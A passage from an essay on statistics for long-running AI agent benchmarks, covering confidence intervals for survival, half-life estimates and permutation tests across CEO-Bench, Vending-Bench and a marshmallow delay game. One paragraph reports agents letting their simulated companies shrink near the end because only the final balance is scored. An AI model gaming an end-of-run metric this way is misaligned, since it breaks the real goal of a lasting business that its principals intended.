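An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. It consists of the survival probabilities that the data do not contradict. For its lower limit, we look for the survival probability p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. If all three runs survive, this means solving

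p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29.

Qwen's true chance of reaching day 500 could therefore be as low as 29%. The two methods give these 95% intervals for the July results:

| Model | Runs that reached day 500 | Greenwood interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 3 of 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.29 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.13 to 1.20 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 3 | −0.20 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.91 |
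| Grok 4.20 | 0 of 3 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.71 |

Some of the Greenwood limits fall outside the range 0 to 1. Software often cuts them off there, but the other end of the interval is still unreliable. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of guiding agents through multi-step tasks. It reports a 99.25% success rate for one method on simulated household tasks, with a 95% interval from 97.78% to 100%. The rate fits 133 successes in 134 attempts, and the interval is close to the normal approximation cut off at 100%. The exact lower limit for 133 out of 134 is 95.9%, so the failure rate could be almost twice the highest rate in the reported interval, and the error is far larger with only three runs.

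The exact interval also gives a lower limit for Qwen's restricted mean. If at least 29% of runs reach day 500, the mean up to that day is at least about 146 days (0.292 × 500). We can't get a higher limit from these runs without assuming a shape for the hazard, because the other 71% of runs might fail almost immediately. More runs would raise the lower limit for survival slowly. If none went bankrupt, it would be 0.48 with five runs in total and 0.69 with ten, and it would take 36 to get above 0.90.

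Grok's upper limit of 0.71 on the probability of reaching day 500 seems far too high for an agent that lasted 36 days on average, because the interval uses only the number of runs that reached day 500. It would be the same if all three runs had failed on day 499. A hazard model would also use the failure times, but it requires an assumption about how the hazard changes over time.

### Intervals with staggered cutoffs

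To compute the exact binomial interval, we need to know whether each run lasted beyond day t. We know this when every run has the same cutoff, but under Vending-Bench's message cap a run might stop on day 90 while the agent is still selling, and we wouldn't know whether it would have lasted beyond day 110. *Pointwise Confidence Intervals for a Survival Distribution with Small Samples or Heavy Censoring* (Fay, Brittain and Proschan, 2013) presents a beta product procedure designed for such data.

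When n runs are at risk, the true survival probability at the next failure is its current value times a random factor. This factor follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution, whatever the shape of the survival curve. Its average is n/(n + 1), so each failure marks only a small drop when many runs are at risk. The procedure multiplies together one such factor for every failure up to time t and takes the 97.5th percentile of the product as the upper limit for S(t). For the lower limit, it multiplies by one more factor, as if the next failure came immediately after t, and takes the 2.5th percentile.

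In the five invented Vending-Bench runs from the previous section, five, four and two runs were at risk at the three failures. One run remained after day 110, when the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 0.3. The beta product interval for that estimate is 0.008 to 0.83. Greenwood's formula gives −0.17 to 0.77, though a survival probability can't be negative. Both intervals are wide because we can learn very little about survival beyond day 110 from five runs with two early cutoffs.

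When no run is cut off before t, the beta product interval is identical to the exact binomial one, and its error rate is guaranteed to stay within the intended level. Fay, Brittain and Proschan simulated more general patterns of independent censoring. In many of these simulations, their beta product procedure kept the error at each end within the intended 2.5%, while competing methods set the lower limit too high much more often than that. This is the more dangerous error for evaluators, because it makes an agent look more reliable than the data justify. In large samples the procedure agrees with Greenwood's formula, so using it routinely has little downside.

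### Comparing two models

All four exact intervals in the table overlap, even those for Qwen and Grok. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so testing for one directly is better. In an exact permutation test, we assume the two models are equally durable, which would make the labels on the runs arbitrary. We then count how many ways of assigning the labels give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

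There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. The most extreme result is that every run of one model outlasts every run of the other, as with Qwen and Grok. One of the 20 divisions gives this result and another gives its mirror image, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. With three runs per model, the p-value can't be lower than this, so no comparison of two models can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, whatever the results.

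The test has almost no power for less extreme pairs. Qwen had no bankruptcies and GPT-5.6 Sol had two, but two failures among six runs land in the same group in 8 of the 20 divisions, so p = 0.4. Qwen and Fable 5 had only one bankruptcy between them, which has to fall in one group or the other, so p = 1.

The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as the sample grows. With four runs per model, there are 70 ways to divide the runs between two models, and the smallest p-value is 0.029. With five there are 252, and the minimum is 0.0079, so Vending-Bench's five runs can detect a very large difference. A leaderboard needs a stricter threshold because it invites many comparisons. The June results covered fourteen models, or 91 pairs. A simple correction for that many tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/91, or 0.00055, and no pair could get below it with fewer than eight runs per model.

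These limits apply to comparisons between two models. A permutation test of whether all the models are equally durable has many more possible arrangements and can give a much smaller p-value. A test that assumes a constant hazard could also give stronger evidence of a difference between Qwen 3.7 Max and Grok 4.20, because it uses the long failure-free period after Grok's last bankruptcy. Few people would doubt that Qwen is more durable than Grok, even with p = 0.1. But many of the comparisons people care about are between models near the top, and three runs can't determine the order of those models.

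### One seed and the best of three runs

Chen and colleagues ran all the simulations with the random seed 42, the number from which the program generates its random events. The simulator has separate random number generators for its different parts, so a company that pays repeatedly for market research always discovers new customer groups in the same order, regardless of what else the agent does. The three runs of a model differ because the model makes different choices in each.

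Using the same seed for every run makes the comparison between models fairer, since no model gets an easier market by luck. However, the three runs measure survival in only one simulated world, and the exact interval for Qwen does not include the variation between worlds. An agent that always survives in one world out of five and always fails in the other four has a 20% overall chance of survival. It would survive all three runs only 0.8% of the time if each run had a different seed, but 20% of the time if the runs shared one. Each time it did, the exact interval would wrongly put its chance of survival above 29%.

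*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a start-up over one year, tested 12 models on three seeds each. If all models get the same seeds, an analyst can still compare them world by world, and the average covers more than one world. Using several seeds would be worthwhile in CEO-Bench even if the number of runs stayed at three.

Chen and colleagues also base much of their analysis on each model's best run, which is the one with the most cash at the end or, if all three went bankrupt, the one that lasted longest. This can be a sensible way to study what a model is capable of, but it exaggerates how long the model usually lasts. If an agent has a 30% chance of reaching day 500, the best of its three runs will get there 66% of the time. With a constant hazard and no cutoff, the longest of three runs lasts on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 times the mean lifetime. The exaggeration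 grows with the number of runs, so it was smaller for Fable 5, which had two usable runs in June, than for the models with three.

The headline result depends on which run is counted for each model. According to the July paper, only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than their starting million. For Sol this must mean a single run, because the other two ended in bankruptcy. Qwen never went bankrupt in July but isn't on the list. An investor who can back many companies might prefer Sol, but an owner with only one company might well prefer Qwen. A table of best runs doesn't show that owner how often each model goes bankrupt.

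### Survival shares at fixed dates

The mean and standard deviation of three run lengths are a poor summary when some of the runs were cut off. A report can instead give the share of runs still going on several days fixed in advance, which takes hardly more space. In July, Fable 5 had all three runs going on days 125, 250 and 375, and two on day 500. Sol had three on day 125 and one on each of the later days. Qwen had three on all four days, and Grok had none left by day 125. Each share is a point on the survival curve, and readers can calculate an exact confidence interval for it.

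*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, a benchmark that would suit this kind of reporting. An agent manages a company's finances for up to 132 simulated months, and the run ends if cash becomes negative. A bankrupt run scores zero, whether it fails in month 3 or month 130. Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted all 132 months. Reporting the share of runs that survived to earlier months would distinguish agents that fail early from those that nearly finish.

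Survival curves would also help show whether failures cluster around particular events. The economy in EnterpriseArena follows a fixed path taken from historical data, with an expansion and a recession in the same months of every run. If many companies fail during the recession, the survival share will drop sharply in those months, which a mean survival time would not show.

The shares should be calculated separately for each model. Han and colleagues found large differences between agents, with a 9-billion-parameter model doing significantly better than a 397-billion-parameter one. In a pooled curve, the weakest agents fail first and the stronger ones remain, so the hazard appears to fall over time even if it is constant for each model.

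## How wide a half-life estimate is after three runs

If we assume a constant hazard, we can use the length of every run, which the exact binomial interval does not use. The estimated half-life is ln 2 × E / r, where E is the exposure (the total length of the runs) and r is the number of failures. We can get both from the July results of CEO-Bench, with E equal to three times a model's mean survival days.

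GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice in 882 days of exposure, which gives a mean lifetime of 441 days and a half-life of 306. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt once in 1,385 days, so its estimated half-life is 960 days. Qwen 3.7 Max had no bankruptcies in 1,500 days, so its half-life has no finite estimate.

On these figures Fable 5 lasts about three times as long as Sol, but one more bankruptcy could have removed most of the difference. Fable 5's half-life estimate would have been 480 days if one of its two surviving companies had gone bankrupt on day 499.

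### The chi-square interval

The usual confidence interval for a constant hazard comes from the Poisson distribution. Suppose an evaluator replaces every failed run with a new one until the total exposure reaches E. With a mean lifetime of μ, the number of failures then has a Poisson distribution with mean E/μ. The lower 95% limit for μ is the value at which r or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which r or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving for both gives

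2E / χ²(0.975; 2r + 2) ≤ μ ≤ 2E / χ²(0.025; 2r),

where χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. Multiplying both limits by ln 2 gives the interval for the half-life.

For Sol, r is 2 and 2E is 1,764. The two chi-square values are 14.45 and 0.484, so the mean lifetime lies between 122 and 3,642 days and the half-life between 85 and about 2,500 days.

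For Fable 5, the same calculation gives a half-life between 172 days and about 37,900 days (104 years). The upper limit is so high because the one bankruptcy might have been bad luck. Even with a half-life that long, three runs like these would have a 2.5% chance of at least one bankruptcy.

With no failures there is no upper limit, because an agent that never fails would produce the same data. There is still a lower limit. The probability of no failure in an exposure E is e^(−E/μ), and setting this to 5% gives

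μ ≥ E / −ln 0.05, or about E / 3.

Qwen's mean lifetime is therefore at least 501 days and its half-life at least 347 days, with 95% confidence. These bounds put the whole 5% error on one side. The lower limits for the other models use 2.5%, which would reduce Qwen's half-life bound to 282 days.

| Model | Failures | Exposure (days) | Half-life (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
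| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 108 | 25 | 8.5 to 121 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 467 | 108 | 37 to 523 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 882 | 306 | 85 to 2,500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1,385 | 960 | 172 to 37,900 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 1,500 | – | at least 347 (one-sided) |

These intervals are approximate. According to NIST, the limits are exact if failed units are replaced in a fixed-length test, but CEO-Bench doesn't start a new company after a bankruptcy. The error seems tolerable here. With three runs of up to 500 days and a true mean of 1,385 days, I calculate that the interval would contain the true mean about 98% of the time, so it is slightly too wide. The zero-failure bound is exact under a constant hazard because no run needs replacing.

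Assuming a constant hazard narrows the estimates most for the weak agents. The exact binomial interval for Grok's chance of reaching day 500 extended up to 71%. Under a constant hazard, the upper limit of 121 days on its half-life reduces that to 6%. The assumption doesn't narrow the estimate for Qwen at day 500. The lower limit of 501 days on its mean lifetime implies at least a 37% chance of reaching day 500, the same limit that the binomial method gives for three survivors out of three at the same one-sided confidence level.

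Assuming a constant hazard also helps with some comparisons. If Grok and Qwen had the same constant hazard, each bankruptcy would be equally likely to fall on any of their combined 1,608 days of exposure, 108 of which were Grok's. The chance that all three bankruptcies would fall on Grok's days is (108/1608)³, or 0.0003. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.0006, whereas the permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.1. This calculation is also approximate, because a bankruptcy shortens the exposure. The same method gives p = 0.27 for Sol and Qwen. It gives no evidence of a difference between Fable 5 and Qwen, because the one bankruptcy between them was about equally likely to happen to either model.

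### What three runs can show

If Fable 5's true mean lifetime is 1,385 days, the probability that three 500-day runs all survive is e^(−1500/1385), or 34%. In that case, Chen and colleagues would have seen no bankruptcies, and Fable 5 would have had the same entry as Qwen. The probability of one bankruptcy is 44%, of two 19%, and of three 3%.

The test also can't give a half-life estimate between 520 and 693 days, or a finite one above 1,040 days. With one failure, the total exposure is between 1,000 and 1,500 days, so the estimate is between 693 and 1,040 days. With two failures, the estimate is at most 520 days, and with three, at most 347. If an agent's true half-life were 5,000 days, the test would give no finite estimate 81% of the time, and otherwise an estimate that was at most about a fifth of the true value.

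Rankings by estimated half-life are therefore unstable among good agents. Two equally durable agents can easily be reported as "960 days" and "no failures observed", and a reader may think the second is much better.

### Failures, runs and dollars

The ratio of each limit to the estimate depends only on the number of failures. NIST tabulates these ratios, and the 95% values show how slowly the interval narrows:

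| Failures | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | estimate ÷ 5.6 | estimate × 39 |
| 2 | estimate ÷ 3.6 | estimate × 8.3 |
| 3 | estimate ÷ 2.9 | estimate × 4.8 |
| 5 | estimate ÷ 2.3 | estimate × 3.1 |
| 8 | estimate ÷ 2.0 | estimate × 2.3 |
| 12 | estimate ÷ 1.7 | estimate × 1.9 |
| 25 | estimate ÷ 1.5 | estimate × 1.5 |

A rough formula is useful for planning. The logarithm of the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√r, so to be within a factor f of the truth 95% of the time, we need

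r = (1.96 / ln f)².

The formula gives 8 failures for a factor of 2 and 23 for a factor of 1.5. It slightly underestimates the number needed because it treats the interval as symmetrical. By NIST's values, the upper limit comes within a factor of 2 only at 12 failures, and within a factor of 1.5 between 25 and 30.

To turn failures into runs, we can use the observed share of runs that went bankrupt. Fable 5 failed in one run out of three, so 8 failures would take about 24 runs. Chen and colleagues give the provider fees for each model's best run, and the following costs assume that every run costs as much:

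| Model | Cost of best run | Runs and cost for 8 failures | Runs and cost for 23 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | $3.64 | 8 runs, $29 | 23 runs, $84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $153 | 12 runs, $1,840 | 35 runs, $5,370 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $265 | 24 runs, $6,370 | 69 runs, $18,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $348 | 24 runs, $8,360 | 69 runs, $24,000 |

The true costs are probably lower, since a bankrupt company stops using tokens. Prices have also fallen. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, highly agentic work costs up to about 45% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, mainly because rereading stored text costs less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists token prices another 20% lower. If a newer model used tokens the way Fable 5 does, 24 runs might cost as little as $2,800. But a newer model may go bankrupt less often. If its failure rate were half as high, an equally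 precise estimate would need twice as many runs.

The number of runs needed is itself very uncertain. One failure in three runs is compatible with a failure rate below 1%, and then 8 failures would take more than 900 runs. Fixing the number of failures instead of the number of runs guarantees the precision, but the amount of testing required isn't known in advance. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes military life tests that continue until a planned number of failures has occurred, after which the total time on test is compared with a threshold.

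For comparison, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs across 18 models on the task of speeding up a small language model's training. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors, and some lasted eight days. This is a large study for long agent tests, but it averages only 8.5 runs per model. Even if every run had ended in failure, each model's half-life would be known only to within about a factor of 2.

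More runs in the same simulated market reduce only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the variance of an average success rate over M tasks into two parts:

variance = (τ² + v/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, v is the average variance of a single attempt on a task, and N is the number of attempts per task. Raising N shrinks the second part but doesn't change τ². CEO-Bench uses one random seed, so if we treat each seed as a task, M, the number of tasks, is 1. Running 24 seeds once each would cost the same as running that seed 24 times and would shrink both parts.

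### Adding a prior

A Bayesian analysis can narrow the interval without more runs. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the hazard before the test, and updates it with the results. If the hazard is constant, a gamma distribution is a convenient prior because its two parameters act like the results of an earlier test. If the prior is equivalent to *a* failures in *b* days, and the test produces *r* failures in *E* days, the updated distribution is equivalent to *a* + *r* failures in *b* + *E* days.

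A prior worth 1 failure in 500 days is quite vague. Under it, the agent's chance of reaching day 500 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the half-life is as likely to be above 500 days as below. For Fable 5, the updated distribution is worth 2 failures in 1,885 days, which gives a 95% probability that the half-life is between 235 and 5,400 days. The upper limit is a seventh of what it was without this prior.

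It is easy to object that the prior does much of the work. One of the two failures behind Fable 5's new interval never happened. For Qwen the prior supplies the only failure, so any upper limit on its half-life would come entirely from the prior. The choice of prior matters too:

| Prior | 95% interval for Fable 5's half-life |
|---|---|
| None (chi-square interval) | 172 to 37,900 days |
| 1 failure in 100 days | 185 to 4,250 days |
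| 1 failure in 500 days | 235 to 5,400 days |
| 1 failure in 2,000 days | 421 to 9,690 days |

At the lower end of the interval, a prior worth 1 failure in 500 days has exactly the same effect as a fourth run of 500 days without a failure. It therefore makes the agent look more durable at the end that matters most for safety. NIST calls a prior worth one failure "friendly" because it always shortens the test a system needs to pass. In one of its examples, engineers need 2,140 hours of testing to confirm a mean time between failures of 500 hours, with 80% confidence and at most two failures. If they start by assuming that the mean time is equally likely to be above or below 600 hours, they need only 1,724 hours, which is 416 fewer.

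I think the objection is right about the lower limit but weaker about the upper one. The chi-square upper limit for Fable 5 is the same as the one from a prior worth 0 failures in 0 days. That prior gives a half-life between one million and ten million days as much weight as one between 100 and 1,000 days. Almost nobody believes this about a language model running a company, so leaving out the prior doesn't make the upper limit neutral.

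The prior can also come from data. The July results cover sixteen models, with 25 bankruptcies in 16,401 days of exposure. Pooling them gives a half-life of 455 days, with an interval from 308 to 703. This estimate is precise, but it assumes all the models have the same hazard, which is clearly false, since Grok's half-life is at most 121 days and Qwen's is at least 347.

A better approach is to assume that each model's hazard is drawn from a common gamma distribution, and to fit that distribution by maximum likelihood to the fifteen models other than Fable 5. This gives a prior equivalent to observing about 0.9 failures in 350 days. With this prior, Fable 5's half-life lies between about 225 and 5,700 days, close to the result from the round-number prior.

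The calculation treats Fable 5 as a typical member of a group that includes Grok 4.20. If newer models tend to be more durable, the prior will pull their estimated half-lives down too far. Pooling also requires all runs to use the same setup. Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 behaved very differently, and did worse, when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of the team's own agent program, so results from one program are a poor prior for the other.

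A prior equivalent to one failure hardly matters after 20 real failures, but it counts as much as the data after only one. An evaluator with so little data should publish the failure count and the exposure next to any Bayesian interval, so that readers can substitute their own prior.

### One or two failures cannot test the constant hazard

All of these intervals assume a constant hazard, and three runs can't tell us whether it is constant. In a Weibull model the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. We can fit this model to Fable 5's runs, with one bankruptcy on day 385 and two cutoffs on day 500, for several values of k:

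| Shape k | Hazard | Estimated median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls over time | 1,990 days |
| 1 | constant | 960 days |
| 2 | rises over time | 670 days |

The estimates differ by a factor of three, and the data don't show which is right. The best-fitting k is about 4.4, but a conventional likelihood-ratio test doesn't reject any value from 0.3 to about 18. Values in that range can describe agents that are unlikely to fail once they survive the first weeks, or agents that nearly all fail at about the same age. NIST recommends at least ten exact failure times for estimating a shape parameter like k. The chi-square interval for Fable 5 is wide, but still too narrow for the median lifetime because it leaves out the uncertainty about k.

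Sol's two bankruptcies may not have been independent. The standard deviation of its three run lengths is 145.7 days, which means the two failures came within 12 days of each other. With a constant hazard, two independent failures would be that close together only about 5% of the time. All the runs use the same random seed, so perhaps both companies met the same difficulty in the simulated market. If so, Sol's interval is too narrow. But this is a pattern noticed after the fact in two numbers, and it could easily be chance.

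The simulation's design gives reasons both for and against assuming a constant hazard. At the start of each simulated week, the agent program clears everything from the history except the instructions and a memory file. The agent's input therefore doesn't grow steadily over the 500 days, which removes one reason for the hazard to rise. But the company's finances carry over from week to week. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, and a company with that much cash is in little danger of going bankrupt the following week.

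For the same reason, a half-life beyond day 500 is an extrapolation. The formula uses only failures and exposure, so Kimi K2.6 has the same lower bound as Qwen. But at its average rate of loss, Kimi's best July run had enough cash left for about 23 more days, compared with about 288 days for Qwen's.

Some agents also seem to plan for the end date. In Sol's best run, the company gradually lost all its customers by day 420, and in Opus 4.8's best run, the company had none left well before the end. Both still finished with more cash than they started with. Taking cash out of the business and letting it shrink is sensible if only the final balance on day 500 counts. So even a perfect estimate of the hazard up to day 500 would be a poor guide to a company that has to keep going.

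Fable 5's "half-life of 960 days" is therefore better expressed as a rate within the observed period, which was one bankruptcy in 1,385 days, or an estimated 30% chance of bankruptcy within 500 days. The debate about METR's time horizons is partly about whether hazards of this kind tend to fall over longer periods.

### Claims based on one long run

AI companies often illustrate a model's endurance with one long successful run. The zero-failure bound applies to such a run directly. In terms of the half-life, it is

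half-life ≥ E × ln 2 / ln 20, or about E / 4.3.

It takes about 43 days of running without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent's half-life is at least ten days.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a group of Claude agents that translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, working "largely autonomously over 11 days". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The agents finished the proof, so the run ended without a failure. With 11 days of exposure and no failures, the 95% lower bound on the half-life is 2.5 days, because a system with that half-life would still complete an 11-day run about one time in twenty.

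This bound concerns how long the same system would probably last on another project of this kind. It doesn't affect the achievement, because a computer has checked the proof, and one success is enough to show that the system can produce it.

Anthropic reports that a number of earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The researchers then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the theorems still to be proved. It is reasonable to leave the earlier attempts out of an estimate for the new setup alone, but they belong in an estimate of how long Claude agents last on such a project in general. If, as an invented example, two attempts had failed after one day each, the exposure would be 13 days with two failures, the half-life estimate would be 4.5 days, and the one-sided lower bound would drop to 1.4 days.

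The bound also assumes that the company would have reported the run however it ended. If a system has only a 5% chance of completing an 11-day run, 14 attempts are enough to make at least one success more likely than not. A reader who hears only about the success can't rule out that there were many failed attempts. Anthropic did mention its failures, which most companies don't do in such announcements, but it didn't say how many there were or how long they lasted.

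The 11 days without failure apply to the team as a whole, including the people who occasionally told it what to work on first. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, so the run contains far more than 11 days of agent time. To use that total as the exposure, we would also have to count failures of individual agents, and there were some. The timeline describes an agent dropping a planned proof after another agent pointed out an error in it, and the agents caught several false statements by checking one another's work.

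The same arithmetic applies to claims about shorter runs. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had seen GPT-5-Codex work independently for more than seven hours at a time (SiliconANGLE, 2025). One seven-hour run without a failure supports a half-life of at least 1.6 hours. TechSpot reports that the financial technology company Ramp ran Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on a machine-learning task, which supports a half-life of at least 8.8 hours. Both figures assume that nobody picked the run because it went well.

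Anthropic writes that in its testing, the latest model, Fable 5.2, can run ambiguous engineering work "for days", but the product page gives no number of runs or failures, so we can't calculate even a lower bound on the half-life. The total running time and the number of failures would be enough for an estimate. For example, if 20 runs had lasted 60 days in total and four had failed, the estimated half-life would be 10 days, with a 95% interval from 4 to 38 days.

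## Delayed-reward tests: Kaplan–Meier curves from thousands of short runs

Bogdanov and colleagues collected 84,540 runs of at most 20 steps, the opposite extreme from three runs of 500 days. Their game copies the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each step, described in the prompt as a minute, the agent answers either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting until the end earns two. Eating is the failure event, and a run in which the agent never eats is right-censored at the last step.

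Eight models played the game, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all far behind today's best. The prompt could give the agent an age (child, adult, senior or none) and an attitude to the treat (craving, liking, neutral or none). It either required or merely allowed the agent to question itself before answering. The agent either played alone or saw what other agents in its group had done. These options produced 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 conditions, with about 165 runs per model in each.

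### The survival curve

About 6.2% of agents ate at the first opportunity and 17.6% ate at some point. These figures seem to be averages over conditions, since 14,025 of the 84,525 valid runs, or 16.6%, ended in eating. After the first step, the risk averaged about 0.7% per step, a ninth of the first-step risk. A constant risk of about 1% per step would have produced the same final share. If the runs are independent, the 6.2% is accurate to within 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain why it is so far above 1%.

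The restricted mean survival time is 16.47 steps. Its limit must be 19 steps rather than the 20 given in the paper, because with a limit of 20 the agents that never ate would alone contribute 0.8245 × 20 = 16.49 steps, more than the total. The difference is probably because the steps are numbered from 0 to 19. With a limit of 19, the agents that ate did so after about 4.6 steps on average.

The paper also reports a median time to eating of 17 steps. This can't be the median of the survival curve, which never falls to one half. It also can't be the median among agents that ate, because if half of them had taken at least 17 steps, their average would be at least 8.5, not 4.6. Perhaps the authors recorded censored runs as failures at the cutoff, took the median in each condition and averaged the results.

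### Why a pooled hazard can fall

The hazard in pooled data can fall even if no agent becomes safer as it waits. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which half the people have a constant hazard of 0.5 and half a constant hazard of 0.1. The combined hazard starts at 0.3. By time 5, only 12% of the survivors come from the high-risk half, so the combined hazard has fallen to about 0.15, although nobody's own risk has changed.

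The marshmallow data could have the same explanation. If 5.5% of runs came from agents that always eat at once, and all other agents had a constant hazard of 0.68% per step, we would get the same 6.2% at the first step and the same 82% at the end. To rule this out, we need separate curves for each model and condition, and the large sample helps here. Bogdanov and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini's hazard is low and nearly flat, Gemini's is concentrated in the first two or three steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's peaks early and rises again after step 14.

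They sorted the models into these groups without a formal test, and they describe Qwen3-235B as nearly flat in one place and as peaking early in another. The amount of data per model also varies more than the number of runs suggests. Of the 13,780 runs in which they could classify the model's reason for eating, only 15 came from GPT-4o mini. By the rough formula for planning life tests, 15 failures determine a hazard only to within a factor of about 1.7, no matter how many runs produced them. Those 15 are also spread over 64 conditions, so we can learn almost nothing from them about which condition matters for that model.

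### A regression on agent-steps

To estimate the effect of each condition, Bogdanov and colleagues fit a discrete-time hazard model. They turn every run into one row of data per step, with a 1 if the agent ate at that step and a 0 if it waited. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* codes patients in the same way, so that someone who died in the third year after diagnosis becomes (0, 0, 1). A censored run is a string of zeros. The analyst then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the rows:

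ln(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here the hazard h is the probability of eating at step t after waiting until then. Each step has its own term αₜ, so the hazard can take any shape over time. The x's are 1-or-0 indicators for the condition and the model.

Censoring needs no special treatment, because the likelihood of a string of zeros is the probability of surviving to the cutoff. Without covariates, the fitted hazard at each step is the number of failures divided by the number of runs at risk. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* explains that multiplying together one minus each hazard gives the Kaplan–Meier curve.

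A coefficient β multiplies the odds of eating at every step by e^β. For a child persona compared with an adult one, β is 2.157, so the odds ratio is 8.65. If an adult persona has a 0.5% chance of eating at each step, the child's chance is 4.2%, and the share of runs that wait through all 20 steps is 90% for the adult and 43% for the child. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the probabilities are small. If the adult's chance were 10%, the child's would be 49%, less than five times as high.

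The model assumes that each odds ratio is the same at every step. An analyst can check this by letting β vary over time, as *Disability and all-cause mortality in the older population* does over ten periods. Bogdanov and colleagues' equation gives each model family one coefficient for all steps, which forces every model's hazard to have the same shape on the log-odds scale. But they report three different hazard shapes, so the coefficients are safest to read as averages over the game.

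### The same game with one model

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2025), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, report 19,200 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. These runs are probably part of the larger data set, because both papers count exactly 15 invalid runs and Gemini has nearly the same number of failures in each. The odds ratios are nevertheless quite different:

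| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini only |
|---|---|---|
| Child vs adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior vs adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes the treat vs craves it | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral vs craves it | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No stated attitude vs craves it | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Self-questioning required vs optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Plays alone vs sees others | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Manakina and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.83 for the effect of playing alone, and conclude that seeing other agents makes eating more tempting. Across eight models the effect disappears (p = 0.514). Gemini accounts for a third of the classified failures, so the other models must on average show a slight effect in the opposite direction. The narrow interval applies only to Gemini with these prompts, and a larger Gemini sample would have narrowed it further without showing whether the effect holds for other models.

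Even for Gemini, the difference was small despite an odds ratio of 0.78. About 76.3% of agents playing alone waited to the end, compared with 75.4% of those that saw others, and the restricted means were 14.95 and 14.65 steps. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing survival probabilities or restricted means instead of hazard ratios, which are harder to interpret correctly. The same advice applies to odds ratios.

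Manakina and colleagues used Greenwood's formula to put 95% bands around their survival curves. At the end of the game, when 75.9% of agents were still waiting, the band extended about 0.6 percentage points either side of the estimate. By comparison, the exact interval for three surviving runs out of three in CEO-Bench was 29% to 100%.

The delayed-reward tests accept only the two exact answers and exclude any step with another answer as invalid. An agent that declares "I won" at the end counts as having waited. These rules hardly matter here, since 15 bad runs out of 19,200 could change the final share by less than 0.1 percentage points. They would matter in a long simulation such as Vending-Bench, where o3-mini's worst run broke down because the model typed its tool calls in the wrong format. Excluding those steps would have removed the failure from the data.

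### How many independent runs are there?

Greenwood's formula treats all runs as independent, but these agents played in groups of six. When they could see one another, one agent's decision to eat could influence the rest. Of the agents that ate in this condition, 5% gave other agents' behaviour or social norms as their reason.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation changes copies of one model. They gave each copy in a group of eight a private brief on a budget decision, then let the group talk for 30 rounds or not at all. Afterwards the copies filled in a personality questionnaire unrelated to the topic. Answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait in the groups that had talked. Zheng and colleagues count each group as one observation, so their main comparison is between eight groups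 and five rather than 64 agents and 40. In one scenario, every group that talked shifted more than every group that didn't. That is the most extreme of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 groups into eight and five, which gives p = 0.0008.

For the marshmallow game, the usual correction is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. In the worst case, all six agents in a group do the same thing and ρ is 1. Gemini's 19,200 runs are then worth 3,200, and the band at the end widens from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, which is still narrow. Manakina and colleagues allow for the grouping in their regression and restricted means, though not in the bands. Bogdanov and colleagues do not mention such a correction.

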